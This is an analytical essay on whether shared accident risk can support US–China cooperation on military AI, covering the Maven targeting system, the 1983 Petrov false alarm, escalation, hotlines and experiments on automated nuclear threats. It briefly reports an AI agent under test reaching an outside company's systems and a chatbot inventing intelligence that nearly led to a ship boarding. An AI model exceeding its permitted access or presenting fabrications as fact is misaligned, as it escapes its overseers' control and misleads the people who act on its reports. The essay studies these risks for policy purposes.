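# Shared accident risk as a basis for US–China cooperation on military AI

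## Military AI, accidents and the US–China rivalry

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work soldiers and officers once did, such as sorting intelligence, recognising objects in images or choosing what to strike. The United States and China both build it, and each sees it as a source of advantage over the other. They also compete over trade, computer chips and influence in Asia, and above all over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and the United States supplies with weapons. Even so, their leaders affirmed in 2024 that people, not machines, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the agreements of 2026 include a plan for a direct line on serious AI incidents.

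One reason officials and scholars give for US–China cooperation on military AI is the risk of accidents, in which an AI system causes harm by doing something that no one responsible for it intended. This can happen because the system malfunctions, its operators misuse it, or it interacts with other systems. They argue that an accident could hurt both countries, whereas a lead in capability helps only one.

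### What militaries use AI for

Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend actions to a commander, who still decides. One such system, the Maven Smart System, runs on software from the American company Palantir. It helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A single team checking those targets one by one would have had less than a minute and a half for each. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

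Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. The Kargu-2, a small four-rotor Turkish drone, uses machine learning to recognise human targets. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* calls it the first weapon that the United Nations identified as operating with autonomy.

Early-warning systems watch for incoming missiles. Since 1970, the United States has had satellites that detect the infrared light from a missile's motor. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, they detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War.

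Nuclear command and control is much broader. It covers all the people, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack and to order or forbid nuclear use. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, for instance, could send launch orders straight to missile silos using special rockets, even after an attack had wrecked the normal chain of command. Soviet documents indicate that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but the leadership did not back it and the system never ran that way, according to the arms control researcher Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Popular accounts instead describe Perimeter as a "dead hand" that would have fired by itself once the leadership was gone.

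Much of this automation is older than modern AI. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish rule-based systems, which follow if-then instructions written by experts, from machine learning, which extracts patterns from many examples. They thought it unlikely that cautious government bureaucracies would lead in adopting machine learning, particularly for nuclear operations. The US military has since moved much faster than they expected in conventional targeting.

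### How the systems fail

A machine-learning system does well on cases that resemble its training examples but may do very badly on others, and war provides few good examples. No country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack on its territory. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), names early warning of such an attack as a task for which enough data may not exist. It adds that AI systems can seem capable in the laboratory and then fail when conditions change. Conventional software can also fail in this way. In 2007, a fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the International Date Line.

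An AI system in unfamiliar conditions usually keeps sorting what its sensors pick up into the categories it has. It may mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier or a cloud for a missile, and give the mistake a high confidence score. An enemy can also cause such confident errors on purpose by feeding doctored inputs to a neural network, the kind of program behind most AI of recent years. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no full remedy.

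Operators are supposed to catch a machine's errors, but they often fail to because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is evidence against it. In flight-simulator experiments, people who had a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed its advice when it contradicted their training. The same thing happened in combat early in the Iraq War of 2003, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases a person had the final authority to fire. Army investigators found that the crews had believed wrong signals from their automated radars, and that the Patriot community had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

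People can also trust a machine too little, which Horowitz and colleagues call a trust gap. They cite experiments in which people preferred a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after a mistake. A commander who distrusts algorithms in this way might dismiss a true warning. Researchers have since tried to measure whether officers tend to trust AI too much or too little.

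On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports cite US officials confirming American involvement and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is still unclear how much the software contributed to the error. If the press accounts are right, Minab was an AI accident caused by operators misusing the software, even if the software did not malfunction. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, saw an older problem in the strike, a false assumption that nobody challenges, and warned that AI can speed it up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S.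 Operations in Iran* (2026) concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. This is harder than always trusting or always doubting the machine, and analysts have little time to do it when operations are rushed.

The last kind of failure needs two opposing systems. Suppose a patrol drone turns towards a foreign warship to get a better image. The ship's defences classify the turn as an attack run and lock on with radar. The drone's software treats the lock as hostile and starts jamming, and the ship fires. Each system has followed its programming, and the exchange may be over before an officer can pick up a telephone. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one event triggers the next with little chance for anyone to intervene, and automation tightens the coupling. Chinese writers have called the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control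 a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans use "hyperwar" for much the same idea. CNAS notes that drones have already figured in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas. The exchange between the drone and the ship is a projection from such cases.

### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side sees as crossing an important line. It is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses that line to gain an advantage, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

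Accidental escalation occurs when a conflict grows because of an act no one ordered or intended. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against British cities.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act crosses a line the actor did not know mattered to the other side. In 1950 American leaders sent UN forces deep into North Korea after dismissing the possibility that China would intervene. China's warnings had been too subtle, and its army entered the war.

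AI could contribute to any of the three kinds of escalation. A drone that fires because of a software fault risks accidental escalation. A commander risks inadvertent escalation by approving a building from a machine's target list without knowing that it also serves the enemy's nuclear command. Threats can deter a government from choosing to escalate, but they do nothing to prevent a software fault and little to stop a government from crossing a line it cannot see.

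The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* finds that inadvertent wars are rare and that, although incidents can escalate a crisis, leaders nearly always authorise the fighting. However, this record comes from crises in which people had time to decide.

### The false alarm of September 1983

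The Soviet Union put its Oko early-warning satellites on combat duty in 1982, after years of spacecraft malfunctions and software problems. The satellites watched the American missile fields from high above northern Europe, at a glancing angle along the edge of the Earth. At this angle, a rising missile would show up against black space, and sunlight reflected from clouds would weaken on its long path through the atmosphere.

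Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, one of these satellites lined up with the sun and a missile field in Montana. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) infer that high clouds over the field reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The computer classified the light as a missile launch and eventually registered five launches. In a 2002 history of the Soviet and Russian early-warning system, Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight.

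Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed the Russian word for "launch", and the system gave its warning the highest confidence rating. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people aboard.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. His superiors had told him to expect a massive first strike, and he later said, "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles" (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). He knew that the satellites were new and unreliable. Ground radar also showed nothing in the air, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. He still put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he reported a false alarm. Forden and colleagues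 write that investigators afterwards tried to blame human error rather than admit that the Soviet Union had rushed flawed hardware into service.

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, disputes the popular account that Petrov alone prevented the alarm from leading to a Soviet launch. The computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, and there were at least three more levels of review above the satellite command centre. At worst, the political and military leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which enables the system to transmit a launch order but does not launch any missiles. Soviet procedure then called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. The British think tank Chatham House also says that Petrov's report prevented a possible preliminary command.

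A machine in Petrov's chair would probably have made the night more dangerous without starting a war. It would have reported five launches at maximum confidence, leaving officers further from the sensors to question them. Five missiles would have met the launch conditions of a machine authorized to fire on warning alone, unless a programmer had included Petrov's rule that so few launches were probably a false alarm. That rule worked partly by luck. Forden points out that if the glint had registered as hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake. On Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, it would still have waited, which suggests that the delay built into the procedure protected both countries more than Petrov's instinct did.

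Machine learning might not have done better. The alignment may have been the first of its kind since Oko went into service, in which case the system's records would have held no example to learn from. The United States also had false alarms. In November 1979, a training tape in a warning computer displayed a massive Soviet attack. Seven months later, a faulty chip produced displays that jumped from two missiles to none and then to 200. Officers cancelled both alerts after checking the raw data from separate sensors.

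### The security dilemma and confidence-building measures

In the autumn of 1983, Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer, a coming NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack. Such fears are part of what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe, and they respond in kind. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, stresses that the problem grows when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With AI, a military that fears its rival will field a system first may also cut short its own testing, making an accident more likely.

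Confidence-building measures are voluntary, usually non-binding steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that make rivals' conduct easier to understand. States can take them alone, in pairs or in larger groups. CNAS sees them as based on the interest all countries share in preventing unintended war.

Whether a shared interest in avoiding accidents can support cooperation between the United States and China, which compete on almost everything else, depends partly on how governments see military AI. The accident frame treats it as a safety problem that threatens all sides, while the race frame treats it as a contest in which one state's gain is another's loss. The same system can fit both frames. A Chinese air-defence system that never mistook an airliner for a bomber would make everyone safer, but it would also be a better weapon against American bombers.

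## The case that AI accidents are a common interest

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made an early case for treating accidents with military technology as a shared risk in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the American military would keep pursuing better technology than its adversaries, partly to deter attacks, but wrote that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". New military technologies are complex and opaque, so even the people who build them sometimes lose control of them. They also spread quickly, often to governments that set lower safety standards or spend less on meeting them. Danzig therefore expected American progress to increase the risk of accidents. He warned that another country's accidental release of an AI system or a pathogen could become "as much our problem as theirs", and concluded that the United States had to help its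 opponents control their technology.

American and Chinese scholars have since applied this reasoning to military AI. They argue that an accident in one state's forces can harm the other state, that neither state gains from the other's accidents, that the two can reduce accidents without changing the balance of power between them, and that joint steps achieve something that separate precautions do not. Accident risk supports cooperation only if all four claims hold. If a rival's accidents were harmless or welcome, for example, a government would have no reason to help prevent them.

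### An accident in one state's forces can harm the other

CNN reported in September 2026, citing four sources, that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot that spring, during the war with Iran, to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off, and special forces began an operation to board the ship. The military called it off at the last moment, after a senior analyst reread the report and found that the intelligence did not hold up. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, retells the story. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it. If the account is accurate, American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a claim that a chatbot made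 up.

Simpler software can also cause trouble between the two navies. *Machine Failing* (2024) ranks an accident at sea among the most likely triggers of a military conflict between the United States and China. It notes that navies depend on navigation software like the software on the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017.

Ryan Fedasiuk, an American analyst, worried most about weapons that respond automatically. In CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), he wrote that a weapon on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and fire back. Nuclear command and control in both countries still required a human decision, but the defensive systems on warships did not. He wanted the two governments to agree on ground rules before such an accident happened. His evidence that AI is fragile included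 more than 1,200 reports of AI systems causing problems since 2017, from car crashes to racially biased hiring. Those reports are good evidence that AI often fails, but much weaker evidence that a failure in one country's forces would hurt another.

Chinese scholars describe a similar chain of events. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a false warning, a misclassified object or an unintended cyber operation could look like a deliberate attack. A government that distrusts its rival may then have too little time or information to discover the error before it retaliates. Xiao also cites a 2026 incident in which an AI agent under test reached an outside company's systems. Since 2019, CISS has held a Track II dialogue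 on AI (unofficial talks between experts) with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

Qi Haotian of Peking University adds in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that the danger grows with the scale on which a military uses AI. When AI fails in an individual weapon or unit, the effects are relatively limited, although they can spread. Once AI links sensors and weapons across a whole theatre of war, an isolated incident can grow into a military confrontation before commanders can contain it. At the strategic level, AI filters information and offers advice at many points, so a leader who keeps full control of the launch order may still base it on flawed analysis.

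Chinese officials usually describe the danger as miscalculation. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and of damage to trust and the strategic balance (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risks of miscalculation and escalation (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Because leaders can miscalculate even when every machine works as intended, the official Chinese concern covers inadvertent escalation as well as the malfunctions that Danzig and Fedasiuk had in mind.

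In most of these accounts, the accident becomes dangerous to the other country because someone there misinterprets it. Danzig's comparison with pathogens therefore only partly fits military AI. A pathogen or a computer virus can cross a border and do damage however anyone interprets it. A faulty targeting system mainly hurts the people near its targets, unless the rival mistakes the strike for an act of war. The Chinese cargo ship is an exception, because the boarding would have harmed its crew directly.

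### Neither side gains from the other's accident

Scientists from both countries have endorsed this claim for civilian AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Huawei and Alibaba. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in it that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur", because everyone would be harmed. They add that a few prominent incidents anywhere can cause enough unease to deny everyone a technology's benefits. They describe research that competitors can share at little risk to themselves, such as standards for managing risk, as an "area of mutual interest".

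They compare this with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete to sell airliners but cooperate on safety information and standards. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying on any aircraft, and a manufacturer loses little commercial advantage by helping a competitor prevent one.

The comparison with aviation is weak for military AI. Making an Airbus more reliable poses no physical danger to a Boeing, but making a Chinese missile more reliable increases the danger to an American ship. Regulators also certify airliners, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. No authority certifies both American and Chinese weapons, and militaries often keep the causes of their accidents secret, as the Pentagon has done with its findings on the Minab school strike.

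Even aircraft makers sometimes gain from a competitor's accident. Airbus overtook Boeing as the world's largest aircraft maker after two crashes led regulators to ground Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. Competition can also make flying less safe. In the 2021 CNAS paper *AI and International Stability*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre cite airliner autopilots as a case in which pressure to beat competitors to market appears to have increased the risk of accidents.

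The case for a common interest is stronger in peacetime encounters. American and Chinese ships and aircraft use the same seas and airspace, and each crew is safer if it can predict what the other side's machines will do. In wartime, an enemy's accident can be an advantage. Iraq lost nothing when American Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An accident may also slow a rival's adoption of military AI. Horowitz (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that early accidents can turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology, and Chinese military leaders might welcome that reaction in the Pentagon.

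Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, makes a narrower claim that avoids much of this difficulty. He argues that the United States and China share an interest in preventing an accident from setting off an escalatory spiral. He and Scharre wrote in 2021 that after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow accepted that a nuclear war might happen but wanted any such war to result from a deliberate decision. A state can want this and still hope that its enemy's weapons fail. The shared interest covers accidents that could start or widen a war, but not the many that would only weaken one side's forces.

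Tsinghua's scholars see the clearest common interest outside the military. Xiao considers AI misuse by terrorists and criminals the most promising subject for early cooperation because it threatens both governments. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as shared dangers, but not accidents with weapons. The two governments may also define harm differently. Lonergan points out that China also worries about what AI could do to Communist Party rule, a fear the United States has no reason to share.

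### Reducing accidents need not change the balance of power

Lonergan finds that the steps the US and China agreed to in September 2026 to prevent AI accidents would not reduce either country's military advantage. If they did, the two countries would have reason to treat safety as part of their AI race. The planned dialogue and incident channel would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of AI power. She classes them as confidence-building measures. Unlike arms control, in which states agree to give up certain weapons or uses of them, they include no enforcement or verification.

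This is why some officials who want the United States to win the race also want to talk to China. Jake Sullivan, who worked to keep the American lead in AI as President Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that diplomacy is essential because competition is so intense. He expects the risk of AI inadvertently triggering a conflict to grow as both militaries use it to make decisions faster. Xiao, at Tsinghua, similarly argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that managed competition "can coexist with selective cooperation".

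The case for a common interest weakens as cooperation becomes more ambitious. A phone line gives neither side a better weapon, but advice on testing might. Horowitz and Scharre proposed common standards for testing military AI but conceded that, if the standards worked, they would make a rival's weapons more reliable and so more effective. They left open whether an adversary's AI would be more dangerous if it were reliable or if it were unsafe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns of a related problem in civilian research, where tests of whether a model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive information that could leak to the other side. The measures most likely to prevent accidents may therefore be the hardest for rivals to agree on.

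Chinese officials also connect AI safety with the balance of power, while American advocates try to keep the two separate. At a summit on military AI, the Chinese diplomat Li Chijiang urged countries to abandon the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and protect the strategic balance, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. An American official who wants to keep the lead could take this as a request to give it up. China worries that AI safety could become a pretext for technological barriers, and it has reason to wonder, since Washington has expanded its export controls while seeking talks on shared risks. Danzig told his American readers that superiority is not the same as security, but he did not ask them to stop seeking superiority.

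The balance of power may affect how likely accidents are. Horowitz expects a state to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces if it is confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. A state that doubts this might automate more to respond faster. Qi fears that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear weapons, leaving the weaker side to "use it or lose it". If both are right, an American lead in finding Chinese missiles could push China towards the kind of automation that makes accidents more likely. The lead would then make the United States less safe, a result Qi describes as winning the race but losing security.

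### Joint steps achieve more than separate care

Militaries already have their own reasons to prevent accidents. Horowitz emphasises that they want systems that work, test them strictly and like to keep control of their most destructive weapons. The case for cooperation therefore depends on dangers that a careful military cannot remove alone.

When the United States or China rushes to field military AI, the other faces more pressure to cut testing short. Horowitz and Scharre call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety. They found the pressure strongest just before and during wars. It may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines and ballistic missiles that matured only after the war. A military that tests for longer on its own may fall behind, so they proposed that governments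 publicly commit to rigorous testing and agree on common standards. However, nobody could enforce or verify those standards, and a general who suspected the other side of cheating would still feel pressure to test less.

Another danger arises when autonomous systems from the two militaries meet. A human officer can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no AI system could follow such broad guidance. Language models have since become much better at interpreting instructions, but foreign officers still cannot tell whether a commander intended what a machine did. Horowitz and Scharre suggested direct talks between the militaries, so each could explain in advance how its machines would behave in contested areas. They also proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the rules American and Soviet warships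 followed at sea.

Horowitz returned to that idea in 2026 and added a reason for it. Convincing a rival that a software failure was an accident is hard, but it may be easier for states that have already exchanged information about their systems. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also wants nuclear states to agree that a person will always control the decision to launch, even if they use AI to detect missiles. He thinks this will be harder for states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, because they may find an automatic response appealing.

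Chinese proposals concentrate on what the two governments should tell each other after something goes wrong. Qi doubts that either country can deal with the dangers of AI alone, and wants a narrow channel for officials to establish whether an anomaly was real and whether it was spreading, leaving blame for later. They would exchange a short list of facts, such as when the anomaly occurred, which sector it affected, how confident they were about its source and what they had done to contain it. A country cannot get this information by taking precautions on its own, because most of it is available only to the country that owns the system.

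Others have considered who would use the channel and when. Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She sees a gap between the companies and universities that understand advanced AI and the governments with the authority to manage a crisis. Sun wants the governments to decide which departments are responsible and which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo also wants clear conditions for making contact. Zhou called for confidence-building measures on military AI as early as 2020, when he was a senior colonel in the Chinese military.

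In September 2026 two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published more specific proposals, which AsiaOne summarises. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University considered what happens when one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. A military hotline would let the first government explain that the action was accidental or still under investigation. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and control or vital infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

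There are reasons to doubt how much these steps would achieve. In a 2018 interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, Danzig said that keeping a person "in the loop" gave little protection, and would give less over time, because the technology was too complex and opaque for people to understand fully. That is a problem for proposals that rely on human control. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre judged that rules of conduct were hard to establish in cyberspace because the United States, China and Russia had no clearly shared interests there. Sisson's proposal is easier to defend because it concerns nuclear command and control, where an error could be catastrophic for both countries.

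Distrust may be the greatest obstacle to cooperation. Retired Chinese officers told Fedasiuk that they saw the Pentagon's principles for "responsible AI" as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. American observers doubted that China was serious about negotiating, since it wanted to ban only a very narrow class of weapons. A hotline would also fail if one side refused to answer, as Chinese officials did in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes such silences to officials' reluctance to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Qi, who favours cooperation, concedes that recognising a common risk is not enough to stop two suspicious countries from reacting to each other's moves.

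## The case that rivalry defeats cooperation, and the case for acting in parallel

Sceptics can accept everything Horowitz, Xiao and Qi write about the dangers of military AI and still expect cooperation to fail. Cooperation would require each government to admit accidents to its rival, keep safety talks separate from other disputes and trust promises it cannot check. Sceptics doubt that Washington or Beijing would do any of this. Experiments also suggest that a government can sometimes gain by making its own nuclear forces more dangerous. Other analysts share much of this distrust but think it matters less, because each country can make its AI safer for its own reasons without an agreement.

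### Reasons to hide an accident

A military that explains a failure may show its rival how to cause another. If a Chinese air-defence radar ignored aircraft flying in a certain pattern, describing the fault to the Pentagon would show American pilots how to get past the radar. Even the short list of facts that Qi wants governments to exchange could be revealing, because confirming an anomaly caused by a covert attack would tell the attacker that the attack had worked.

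Some American supporters of talks have strengthened this objection. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that Americans learn from talks where China's AI is succeeding and failing. Without talks, she said, the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official could take her remark as a reason to say very little in them.

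The US government is just as careful with its secrets. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced AI models. The thresholds it uses will stay secret because they could reveal what American cyber forces can do, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). Officials who keep these thresholds secret are unlikely to tell China why an American weapon failed.

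### Talks as a lever on other disputes

Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that Chinese diplomats used the 2024 Geneva talks to complain about American chip export controls. He concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

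Americans have also proposed linking chip controls to AI safety. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China's suspicion that AI safety is a pretext for technological barriers extends to the talks themselves. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV has voiced this suspicion, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

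Disputes unrelated to AI can also stop talks. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel asked two small groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue. The first group, seven former US officials who were all veterans of government talks with China, gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The second group, six people who worked on AI safety or in Track II talks, was more hopeful about almost every topic.

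Thirteen people from one diplomat's network are too few to support firm conclusions, and the former officials' experience comes from years of broad, quarrelsome negotiations. Both groups still thought cooperation would be valuable, and Kimmel favours talks that begin with simple exchanges of information.

### Promises that nobody can check

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talking to China but opposes signing anything that limits American AI. Its *AI Dialogue with China* gives two historical warnings. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around those limits. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history.

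The Soviet case is much closer to the AI problem. Japan left openly, and anyone could measure a battleship. AI has no equivalent of tonnage, and an outsider cannot tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it. But both warnings concern agreements that limited weapons, so they are weaker objections to a hotline, and R Street itself supports crisis channels.

Human control is especially hard to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles, but an hour after they leave, a software update could let a launch system fire without an officer's approval. Even an honest demonstration would show only that someone has to press a button, not whether that person has the time and information to refuse, which was the difficulty in the Patriot shootings and perhaps at Minab. Washington and Beijing had a similar problem with their 2015 agreement not to support the theft of trade secrets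 "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel notes that neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

McGuire thinks no AI safety agreement with China can be verified under present conditions. He approves of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons but calls nuclear use "likely a class of one". He thinks there is no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

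### Automation that pays because it is dangerous

Advocates of cooperation assume that a dangerous nuclear system is bad for everyone, including its owner. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested a case in which the owner may benefit. Horowitz also argues that rivals share an interest in preventing accidental escalation.

Their theory starts with a weakness in nuclear threats. A leader who fires at another nuclear power invites destruction in return, so the other side may not believe the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a leader deliberately raises the risk that events will get out of hand. This is usually compared to two drivers speeding towards each other, one of whom throws the steering wheel out of the window. A computer with orders to launch could serve the same purpose, because it would launch even if doing so were suicidal,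 unless someone programmed it not to.

The experiments asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other Russia's AI launches automatically if its early-warning systems detect such an attack. In both versions British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second the automatic system is switched on.

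In the first two studies, each member of the public read only one version. In the first study, the automated threat said that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second study, which made an effect harder to find. The third study used the milder wording with Members of Parliament (MPs). Each MP read both versions, in random order, because there were so few of them.

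| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39% either way |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
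| Belief that Russia would launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Automation did not make respondents significantly more afraid of Russia in general or more willing to spend on defence. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected both to increase, and infer that automated threats do less harm to the side making them than they had thought. But fear of Russia was already high in both versions, so it had little room to rise.

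The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They were less willing to cross the line when a machine was involved, although they thought a nuclear attack equally likely in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates in that version, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

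These results weaken the claim that nobody gains from accident risk. Members of the public thought an accidental launch was more likely under automation, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could help the side making the threat. A government could therefore want its rival to worry about accidents, even though an accident would be a disaster for both. The evidence is modest, since it comes from surveys in one country about a Russian threat, and the MPs who backed down did not expect more accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz say the incentive to automate is limited because automation did not affect MPs' belief in the threat, and they argue that countries should not adopt such systems.

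The coercive benefit of an automated launch system also depends on adversaries believing it exists, so a leader who wanted that benefit would have to announce the system, demonstrate it or at least hint at it. Coercion is therefore a poor motive for secretly breaking a promise of human control. A state that automated its forces to make sure it could retaliate after a first strike would have less reason to tell anyone.

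### Acting in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks trust between the two countries is unrealistic but unnecessary. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would be domestic. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he adds that coordination is unlikely to take the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too".

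Something like parallel action is already happening with civilian AI. California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report serious safety incidents, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. These reports may make companies more careful, but they go to each country's own authorities and do not inform the other government.

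Talks still have two uses in Sheehan's plan. First, the countries could share ways of testing whether an AI model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Some of these methods might also help a rival build better AI, so he suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Second, each government would learn what the other is doing about safety, which matters because officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it is taking none.

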